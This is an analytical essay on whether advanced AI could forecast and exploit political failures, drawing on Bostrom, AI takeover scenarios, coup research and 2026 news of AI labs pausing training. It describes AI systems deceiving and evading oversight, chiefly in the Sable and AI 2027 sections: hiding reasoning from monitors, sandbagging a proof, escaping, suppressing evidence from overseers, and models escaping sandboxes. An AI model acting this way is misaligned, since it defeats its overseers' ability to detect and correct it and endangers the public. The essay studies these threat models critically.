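# Can advanced AI predict and exploit the failures of human political systems?

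## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Political institutions sometimes fail at what they exist to do. A cabinet may ignore warnings of a threat, a governing coalition may split over a minor quarrel, or a defeated president may refuse to leave office. Political scientists study such failures for patterns, and party strategists, intelligence services and revolutionaries try to take advantage of them. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a sufficiently capable system could do both much better. They think it could predict how a government, an alliance or a public will divide under pressure, and exploit the division by acting on that prediction to benefit itself or its user.

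The claim matters to arguments about catastrophic risk because exploiting political failures is one of the main mechanisms in many scenarios where an AI takes control. An AI system starts out without territory, police or soldiers, and the people who might oppose it have all three. That imbalance would matter less if the AI could count on those people to quarrel, hesitate or back the wrong side.

### Two abilities in Bostrom's account

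The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim an influential form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Chapter 6 covers the "superpowers" that could let an AI gain control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing and social manipulation bear most directly on politics. An AI would use strategizing to reach distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants.

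Bostrom's argument doesn't require the system to have these abilities from the start, because an AI that is good at AI research might build its own social skills. A blogger's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote him as including "political acumen" among the skills a system could develop as needed. A system's lack of political skill today is therefore only weak evidence against his argument.

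But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that could outplay any single campaign manager would fall well short. It would have to outplay the campaign managers, intelligence services, journalists and courts together, along with any AI systems they use.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of the book that the reading group quotes, doubts that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom points to the small increase in brain size that gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He also asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison for a superintelligence and a human than Bostrom's human and mouse. Anyone making the claim therefore has to show how superior thinking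 would lead to control over institutions, though the objection does not refute Bostrom.

### Five steps

Doing so takes more than one skill. For an AI to profit from a political failure, five things have to go right:

1. *Find a weakness.* The AI identifies a point at which an institution may fail, for example a governing coalition whose smallest party has reasons to leave.
2. *Forecast how it will play out.* It estimates whether and when the party will leave, and what the other parties will do then.
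3. *Know which action would change the outcome.* It works out what would make the party leave sooner, or stay.
4. *Be able to take that action.* It has the money, the audience, the office or the human helper that the action requires.
5. *Keep the plan working when others respond.* The prime minister offers concessions, a newspaper investigates, a rival makes a move of its own, and the plan survives.

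The steps are not equally hard. Most people who follow politics can name their own government's weak points, but far fewer can predict when one will fail. The fourth step depends at least as much on resources as on thought. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, stresses that cognitive capability does not automatically confer political power. A system needs some way to act on the world, though this can be a person who follows its advice. The paper also distinguishes technical skill from "strategic competence", the ability to allocate resources, anticipate other agents' responses, revise plans and adapt when the first actions fail. This is roughly the fifth step, and anyone who proposes such a scenario should explain why the system would have this ability. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that extra intelligence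 helps much with long-range strategy.

### What multiplication shows, and where it misleads

A plan can be unlikely to work even when each of its steps is likely to succeed, so multiplying the probabilities is a useful check on a confident story. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole plan then has about a 33% chance of working (0.8⁵). At 50% a step, the chance drops to about 3%.

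The check is easy to misuse, though. The multiplication is correct only if each probability already takes the earlier successes into account, and people who estimate the steps one at a time tend to forget this. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be very good at politics, with a 95% chance of success at each of five steps, or hopeless, with a 5% chance at each. The chance of success at any single step is then 50%, and multiplying the five chances gives 3%. But success at one step makes success at the others more likely, because they all depend on the AI's political skill. The true figure is about 39%, because half the time the AI is very good, and in that case it completes all five steps 77% of the time.

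Dependence between steps can also lower the odds. The actions most likely to change an outcome are often the most visible, and a visible action tends to provoke the kind of response that could make the fifth step fail.

Retries also improve the odds. A plan with a 3% chance, tried against 23 different targets, has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent. Retrying individual steps helps even more. If the AI can make three attempts at each 50% step, it gets through any one step 87.5% of the time and through all five 51% of the time. But that assumes it can tell when an attempt has failed and can then try again. Writing three rival forecasts of a coalition's future doesn't count as three useful attempts, because the analyst can't know which is right until events unfold. A failed attempt at the fourth or fifth step may also put every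 later target on guard.

Critics of AI risk arguments rightly complain that a single detailed scenario piles up burdensome assumptions. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) responds by looking at paths of the form "A or B or C", where any one of them would be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using one product for every path, because a single zero makes the whole result zero, even though some factors are not necessary on every path. For example, a plan hardly needs a fifth step if its action decides a vote the next morning.

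The 33% and 3% figures are estimates of how often one particular plan works on the first attempt, not of the risk that some plan eventually works.

### A weak version and a strong one

The claim has a weak and a strong version, and people who argue about it often defend different ones. The weak version is that AI gives whoever uses it an advantage in politics through somewhat better forecasts, better-chosen messages and quicker reactions. The strong version is that an AI could reliably steer a society to an outcome of its choosing. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument on a site of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a premise of the strong kind, which it ties to chapter 6. According to that premise, a superintelligence would be intellectually and physically capable of taking command of whatever it could use on the planet, including people.

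The weak version requires an improvement at only one step. A party that learns a week before its rivals which of their allies is wavering has an advantage, even if it often fails to use it. The strong version requires all five steps to work reliably, many times in a row, against opponents who have noticed what is happening. Evidence for the weak version therefore gives only limited support to the strong one. For example, a tool that moves two voters in a hundred from one side to the other can decide a close election but won't change the result of a landslide.

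An intermediate version of the claim may matter more than either extreme. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He thinks it may be unwise to focus only on the decisive kind. The same distinction applies to politics. Keeping a legislature deadlocked for six months is easier than getting it to pass a particular law, because many different quarrels will produce a deadlock, while only a few sequences of events will produce the law. An AI that could disrupt a society but not steer it would fall short of the strong version of the claim, but could still do great harm.

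### Who is acting

The claim also changes depending on who exploits the failures. The actor could be a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, or a group of people who seek power using an AI that does exactly what they ask.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate misalignment from misuse because the two have different causes and call for different safeguards. For a misaligned system they list seven factors: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. For misuse they reduce the list to capability, access, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. They do not call the dropped factors irrelevant, but these matter less in misuse because a general or a party leader already has persistence and some grasp of strategy, and can use the AI just for analysis.

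People with an office, a budget or a security service already have much of the fourth of the five steps, the means of action, before they use any AI. They may need help only with the first three. A misaligned AI might be stronger on those three but still have to acquire its means of action from nothing, while concealing its aims from the developers who can shut it down. The weak version of the claim is enough to make the human case worrying, but worry about a misaligned AI acting alone seems to require something closer to the strong version.

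### The vocabulary of forecasting

Whether an AI could manage the second and third steps is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have a standard way to measure forecasts. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a coalition government will fall before the end of the year. If it falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it survives, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. (Some researchers add up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles all these figures.)

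Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says so will average 0.16, while one who exaggerates to 100% or hedges at 60% will average 0.20.

A *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. If 20 of 100 similar coalitions fell within a year, the base rate is 20%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about another such coalition should start from that figure. Base rates also help in judging a forecaster's skill. Where coups happen in 2% of country-years, someone who answers "2%" for every country every year will earn a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks very good but takes no insight into any particular country. A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate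 on the same questions.

*Superforecasters* are people whose record in forecasting tournaments places them among the most accurate. A typical superforecaster might have answered hundreds of questions, such as whether a given prime minister will still hold office in June, and been more accurate overall than nearly everyone else.

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event if some other event happens. The coalition may have a 20% chance of falling in general, but a 70% chance if the leader of its smallest party resigns. A *causal forecast* estimates how much an action would itself change the probability. Such leaders may resign mostly when their party has already decided to leave the coalition, so forcing one out in a calm month might raise the chance of collapse from 20% to only 25%, rather than to 70%.

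This is the difference between the second and third steps. Forecasting tournaments mostly test the second, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. A causal forecast is much harder to score, because nobody can observe the same country in the same year without the action. A good record on ordinary questions therefore does not show that a forecaster, human or machine, knows which action would bring about a desired outcome.

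### What a cascade has to specify

Many versions of the claim rely on a cascade, in which one action sets off a chain of reactions that ends in collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that this could happen in a sufficiently vulnerable system, and that the AI need not stay active once the failures have begun. But they require a specific account of the action that starts the cascade, the mechanism by which it spreads, and the barriers that would have to fail.

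"AI disinformation brings down the coalition" hints vaguely at the first of the three and omits the other two. A version that met the demand might run as follows. On the eve of a budget vote, a forged recording appears in which the finance minister insults the smallest party. Its members believe the recording, and its leaders fear their members more than losing office, so they walk out. For that to happen, the minister's denial, the forensic analysts, the newspapers and the option of postponing the vote must all fail to prevent the walkout within a day or so. This version is less impressive but much easier to check, because one can ask how long analysts take to expose a forgery and how often governments in trouble postpone votes.

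Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a cascade can branch, stop or reverse, and that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same source of information. If the newspapers and the party leaders are waiting for one laboratory's verdict on the recording, the coalition has fewer safeguards than it appears to have. They judge the harm of synthetic content by its effect on people's ability to coordinate and respond, rather than by its quantity.

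Their framework is conceptual, and they give no calibrated probabilities. They suggest measuring narrower things instead, such as the chance that someone detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance that intervention succeeds after detection. Both are conditional forecasts, and as with other such forecasts, a good outcome after an intervention does not by itself show that the intervention prevented the harm.

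## How could political failure help an AI, or people using one, to gain power?

Accounts of how humanity could lose control to AI, or to a few people who own it, differ widely on the role of politics. In some, a hidden planner exploits people's divisions, while in others people divide without any help and an AI or another group benefits. Four accounts from 2025 cover most of this range, and they differ greatly in how much anyone has to foresee.

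### A covert planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to ban further AI progress by treaty. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable begins to reason in a form that the company's monitors cannot recognise, and plans to escape.

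Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have failed to prove since 1859, but it holds the proof back. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, which made a video version, gives the book's reason: a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". This is a forecast about an institution, but an easy one, because anyone could guess without a detailed model of Galvanic's managers that they would closely examine an AI that had just proved the hypothesis.

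Once Galvanic sells Sable to other companies, the copies coordinate, steal the file containing the trained system and set up an instance that no one monitors. They spend months collecting money and human helpers. Sable worries most about competition from other AIs, so it ruins rival companies' training runs, creates scandals and stirs up conflict between researchers and their employers. These efforts are the closest the plot comes to setting human groups against each other, and some military laboratories still remain out of Sable's reach.

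Most of Sable's further gains in power come from a pandemic. An engineered virus causes a mild cold and then, a month later, cancers. A desperate world devotes every available chip to running a smaller version of Sable, which can design cures for individual patients. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory.

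Sable therefore has to foresee that frightened governments will give computing power to whatever cures people. This coarse forecast is quite possibly correct, but it could fail. In the story, the researcher arrested for releasing the virus claims that his AI suggested the work. If the public heard this, it might demand that governments switch AI systems off, so Sable is relying on the need for cures to outweigh suspicion of AI. It also has to stay hidden for years, while any one of many people could expose it.

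Yudkowsky and Soares present the plot as one possible path, not as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they grant that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path unlikely, but they think the outcome is easier to predict. They compare it to playing chess against a strong program, where you can predict that you will lose but not which moves the program will make. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that they chose arbitrarily among Sable's many options. For example, Sable tries to get access to biological laboratories by bribing researchers, funding foreign laboratories and promoting laboratory robots at the same time.

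Such retries lower the precision that each forecast needs, though a researcher who reports a bribe gives the police a reason to look for other bribes. The chess comparison assumes much of what is in dispute, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, sees the whole board and plays someone who isn't allowed to turn it off. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

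### A race that no one will leave

Some people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's worry think Sable's plan is more elaborate than it needs to be. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2025), complains that the story uses hacking and bioweapons to "earn" the scene in which people put an AI in charge of the economy. He expects people to do that anyway, because it will make economic sense. Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025 that reflects this view.

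In the scenario, researchers at OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, find signs in September 2027 that their system Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. In response, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The authors remark in their summary that these people would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4.

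Agent-4 does nothing in the story to win that vote. It has tried to hide its aims and failed, and it survives because the committee fears losing to China. In the story's second ending, two members vote the other way, so the same committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain's researchers gather enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 is lucky in the first ending, because an AI that wanted to be sure of the result would have had to know which members were wavering and what would change their minds.

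Political foresight matters later in the scenario, when Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, learns from the company's emails and messages what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and makes sure that none appears. That takes a causal forecast, the third of the five steps. *AI 2027* presents this forecast as fairly easy, because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. Its summary describes wider deployment as "what the humans wanted to do anyways". Agent-5 does eventually play the United States and China against each other, but by then it already advises most senior officials in Washington. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same case about the United States in Beijing.

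OpenBrain also keeps arguing for the race when its circumstances change. While DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain can't pause because it might lose its lead. When the gap grows to three months and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty, the company's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. An AI that benefits from the race doesn't have to predict who will be ahead, because the people running it will find a reason to continue in either case.

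More competitors would probably make stopping harder. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only one month behind it. If a company in that position stopped for six weeks while its rivals continued, it could fall to third place.

The scenario shows that an AI under suspicion could survive the moment when it is most at risk without being good at politics. It doesn't show how a real committee would vote, because the vote is invented and the scenario includes both outcomes.

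### A small group takes the state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who want power for themselves and have AI that obeys them. They begin Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from the fact that even dictators depend on others, because soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse to cooperate. They describe three ways in which AI much more advanced than that of 2025 could remove this check:

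- A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone.
- The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the government or the army later adopts.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and outmatch everyone else in weapons design, hacking and strategy.

A traditional coup takes a lot of political judgement. The paper cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army didn't intervene. Whether it intervenes depends partly on what each officer expects the others to do, which a plotter can easily misjudge.

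In the report, AI often helps plotters by removing the need for that judgement. Someone who commands enough autonomous weapons doesn't have to guess which colonels will obey. In one of the report's illustrations, the military still consists of people, but most of them rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already happened. They don't need to predict what the officers will believe, because they control the source the officers rely on.

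AI could help someone gain power in several ways, including through ordinary political strategy. The authors suggest that a leader with exclusive access to a large AI workforce could use it to win elections, form alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks and balances, while plausibly denying doing so. This slower path, which political scientists call backsliding, needs more political forecasting than anything else in the report, because voters, judges and party colleagues can all react along the way. In the authors' illustration, the leader's party wins landslides through "perfectly calibrated messaging". This assumes something close to the strong version of the claim, which they don't argue for.

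The risk of backsliding depends on how much better the leader's AI is than everyone else's. If the opposition and the courts could use equally good systems, they might spot the legal loophole in the same week as the leader. This is presumably one reason the authors want developers to share strategic capabilities widely. They also suspect that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Such people would need little foresight beyond recognising the opportunity.

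Hidden loyalties require much longer preparation. A company head would have to insert them into one generation of AI, have each generation pass them to the next, and get them through the army's tests, perhaps years before any crisis. But the difficult predictions are technical, such as whether an auditor will find the loyalty.

The military versions have their own weak point, because all but one require armed forces to deploy fully autonomous weapons on a large scale, and the authors accept that armies will be cautious about this. They expect competition between states to overcome that caution, so their argument relies on the same kind of rivalry as *AI 2027*. They also warn that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, in which case the coup could succeed but the AI could later take power from them.

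### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control even if nobody wants power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. For over a century, around 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and must keep these people reasonably content.

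AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens through a series of sensible decisions. A finance ministry might automate its tax offices because software costs less than clerks, and a general might buy autonomous weapons because the neighbouring country has them. If AI companies paid most taxes, the government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or productive. With an automated police force, it would also have less to fear from a strike or a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but with politicians who rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

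Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop this even if they notice and object, because the pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government or firm that holds back also risks losing to those that don't, a standard collective action problem. They believe no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

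The argument depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything, including the work of government. The comparison with oil only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state can lose some of its financial dependence on its citizens without abandoning them. Voters could also act while they still have influence, for example by giving every citizen a legal claim to a share of AI revenue. The paper allows that people might grow richer through such payments but still lose their say in how the economy and the state develop.

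Foresight would mostly help the victims here. A parliament that saw the problem twenty years ahead might secure its citizens' position while they still had some bargaining power. The process can continue without anyone foreseeing anything, and strictly speaking no one exploits a political failure, because no one acts on a prediction of it.

### How much foresight each route needs

None of these accounts measures foresight, so the last two columns of the table are judgements based on what has to happen in each.

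| Route | Who acts | Political failure used | How far ahead the actor must see | How precise the forecast must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert planning (Sable) | A misaligned AI | Poor oversight inside a company; dependence on AI in an emergency | About three years | Coarse about how people react to a crisis; much finer about what would expose the plan |
| Rivalry (*AI 2027*) | Competing companies and governments, and later a misaligned AI | No one will stop while a rival continues | Not at all before the vote; months afterwards | Low, because the committee already leans towards continuing |
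| Coup (Forethought) | A head of state, an officer or the head of an AI company | Weak checks on who controls AI; officers and officials who go along | Very little for an opportunist; years for backsliding or hidden loyalties | Low where machines replace people; high where voters, judges or officers can still refuse |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No one in particular | Institutions neglect people whom they no longer need | Not at all | None |

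If these accounts are even roughly plausible, a catastrophe could happen without anyone being able to bring it about reliably. Suppose a committee like the one in *AI 2027* would make the wrong choice half the time. Humanity would then face a 50% chance of missing its last good opportunity to stop the AI, even if no intelligence could have predicted or influenced the vote. Someone who doubts that a machine will ever steer a parliament has a good objection to some of Sable's methods and to the landslide elections in the coup report, but that objection hardly weakens the examples of the 6–4 vote and the automated tax office.

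The routes to power that need little prediction depend on other conditions. In *AI 2027*, the AI must be misaligned, escape detection after the vote and receive factories and weapons from people who trust it. Gradual disempowerment requires machines to replace people almost everywhere and voters to fail to protect themselves even though they can see it happening. Either account could be wrong for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

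### Rivalry and restraint in 2026

The central idea of *AI 2027* is that fear of a competitor prevents a company from stopping, and we can begin to check this against what companies do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, which Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders reason in much the same way about DeepCent. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise when doing so became difficult, but the company evidently did not want to be bound by it while rivals were close.

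In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate, joint slowdown, but did not ask their employers to stop.

Companies then began to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed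 competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. China dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War tactic", according to a TechRadar headline.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access for the models. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified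 this.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It took these steps less than two weeks after a stock market flotation that raised $81.3 billion (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), when new shareholders might have been expected to want speed.

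These pauses count against the simplest reading of *AI 2027*. Companies with close rivals did stop, and OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors. But OpenAI acted after its own models had broken out of their restrictions, which is much clearer evidence than the odd test results the fictional committee had to judge. No incident prompted Anthropic's pause, but its smaller research projects continue. Six weeks is also less than the two-month lead OpenBrain refused to risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the broader criticism that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, gives others a reason to race as well.

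Both companies now want rules that would bind their competitors too. OpenAI has called for common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones, and Amodei argues that only legislation can secure wide compliance. He has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Extending it while competitors kept training would be stronger evidence against the mechanism in *AI 2027* than any pause so far.

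## Why do political institutions fail in recurring ways?

An AI company that would slow down only if its rivals did too has a problem that economists and political scientists know well. Researchers have found versions of it among taxpayers, soldiers and voters. They have also found several other ways that people allow an outcome most of them don't want. Knowing these mechanisms helps with finding a weakness, the first of the five steps, but much less with forecasting when that weakness will matter.

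### Collective action

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of why people with a shared interest can fail to organise to pursue it, as many political scientists of the time assumed they would. A benefit such as a lower tax or cleaner air reaches everyone in the group, including members who did nothing to bring it about. In a large group, one person's contribution hardly changes the result, so a self-interested member leaves the work to others. If most members reason like this, the work doesn't get done, even though they all want the result.

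Suppose a proposed law would take $20 a year from each of 10 million taxpayers and give the $200 million to ten companies. Suppose also that a $1 million campaign would certainly stop the law, and that each dollar donated adds equally to the chance of success. A taxpayer who gives $20 then raises that chance by 0.002 percentage points. In the law's first year, this is worth $4,000 to taxpayers as a whole, but only 0.04 cents to the donor. Each company stands to gain $20 million a year, so it would be willing to pay for a rival campaign by itself.

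Olson therefore expected small groups with a lot at stake to beat large groups whose members each lose a little. He saw two main ways for a large group to organise. It can force people to contribute, as a state does with taxes, or offer contributors something others can't have, such as the insurance some unions provide only to members.

Some of the best-known evidence comes from alliances. In 1966 Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger members tended to spend a larger share of national income on defence than the smaller ones, which could rely on them for protection. There are exceptions, such as Poland, which in 2024 spent a larger share of its income on defence than the United States did. Poland borders Russia and Belarus, so its army directly protects Poland as well as the alliance, and it has less reason to leave defence to others.

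Voting is harder for Olson's logic to explain. One vote almost never decides a national election, yet more than 150 million Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election. Many of them evidently vote out of duty or loyalty, or to avoid shame. Someone who wanted to push through an unpopular measure could still use Olson's logic by spreading the burden so thinly that few of the people it hurts bother to resist. But this is safest with measures that nobody feels strongly about, and those can be hard to identify in advance.

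### Divide and rule

Olson's taxpayers stay passive on their own, but a ruler who fears his subjects can also make it harder for them to cooperate. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) uses this strategy to explain how rulers who enrich themselves at their citizens' expense can survive, even though the citizens could remove them by acting together.

Suppose a ruler takes 40 a year from the farmers and 40 from the miners, and only joint resistance can remove him. If the farmers revolt and the miners join them, the ruler falls and the miners keep their 40. But the ruler can respond by cancelling the miners' 40 and paying them another 10, taken from the farmers on top of their usual 40. The miners now gain 50 by siding with him and only 40 by resisting, so they side with him. The farmers can foresee that a revolt would leave them paying 50 instead of 40, so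 they never start one.

The ruler keeps collecting 80 a year and never has to pay the 10, so the strategy is cheap for him. It is also hard to detect. An outsider would see two quiet groups and might conclude that they were content, or that they hated each other, when they are responding to an unspoken offer.

The example covers only one year, though, and the ruler will presumably tax the miners again once the farmers have given up. Miners who look ahead will also count what they would save in later years. If each year matters half as much to them as the year before, resisting is worth 40 + 20 + 10 and so on, which adds up to 80. To win them over, the ruler must cancel their tax of 40 and pay them more than 40 besides. He may be unable to raise that much from the farmers, but he could pay it from oil revenue or foreign aid. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect this kind of rule to be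 more common where the ruler has such income and the opposition is short-sighted. They also think it depends on weak institutions, because the ruler can't carry out his threat against the farmers if a court or parliament can stop him from changing one group's taxes overnight.

Their evidence consists mostly of histories of rulers such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who governed Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) for more than thirty years. These histories fit the model, but we can't learn how often the strategy fails from rulers who lasted that long.

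Divide and rule failed at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, in August 1980. The managers offered their striking workers a pay rise, and the strike's leader, Lech Wałęsa, declared the strike over. Strikers from smaller workplaces, who had no such deal, protested that the authorities would crush them if the shipyard settled alone. Enough shipyard workers stayed to keep the strike going, and two weeks later the government agreed to allow independent trade unions. The shipyard workers had spoken to the other strikers face to face, and some cared what happened to them. Anyone who wants to divide two groups has to know whether they talk to each other and how loyal they are to each other, and neither is easy to observe until someone makes an offer.

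### Officers who back the winner

A ruler also depends on the people who carry weapons for him. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) examines why some military coups succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to Danny Orbach's review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), scholars had mostly treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger and more competent side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins.

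Singh rejects both views. The two sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they are reluctant to start a civil war. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They felt responsible for their soldiers and had their own futures to consider, so they joined the side they expected to win.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Suppose an officer favors neither side and only wants to avoid ending up with the losers. He should join the rebels if he thinks they have a better than 50% chance of winning. If he dislikes the rebels, he might require 60%. But their chance depends largely on how many other officers join, and those officers are trying to guess what he will do. The same army, with the same opinions, may therefore support or suppress a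 coup, depending on what its officers expect one another to do.

This explains why plotters try so hard to seize radio and television stations. Singh advises them to use the broadcast to announce that the coup has already succeeded and that the rest of the army supports it, rather than to explain why it is just. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. If officers believe the announcement, they join the coup, which makes the announcement true.

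The same process worked against the plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991. They had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. As Orbach summarises Singh's account, Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

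Singh also finds that coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by captains or majors, which fits his theory because officers are more likely to believe a general who claims the army's support. But generals also command more troops, and a plot strong enough to capture the television station may have been likely to win anyway. The interviews have a weakness too, because after a coup an officer has good reason to say that he thought only of his soldiers' safety. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the study leaves out many European, Chinese and Japanese coups because it starts in 1950.

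One omitted case is the coup attempt of February 1936 in Tokyo, in which junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers and occupied much of the city centre. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to suppress the rebellion and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Japanese officers regarded his word as divine, and within three days the coup was over. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast their message, much as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

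The emperor and Erdoğan probably both changed what officers expected of each other, which would fit Singh's theory. But this explanation makes the theory less useful for predicting coups, because a plotter would have had to know beforehand that the emperor's order could outweigh the rebels' early success in Japan, and that capturing a station would not be enough in Turkey. The hacked AI adviser in Forethought's coup report would avoid the Turkish plotters' problem, because it would work like the country's only radio station.

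### Voters who forgive their own side

In a democracy, voters are supposed to remove leaders who abuse their power. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested whether Americans care enough about democracy to do this. More than 85% of Americans agree in surveys that democracy is better than any other form of government, but they can agree without giving anything up. Graham and Svolik therefore had people make choices that would show what they would give up for democracy.

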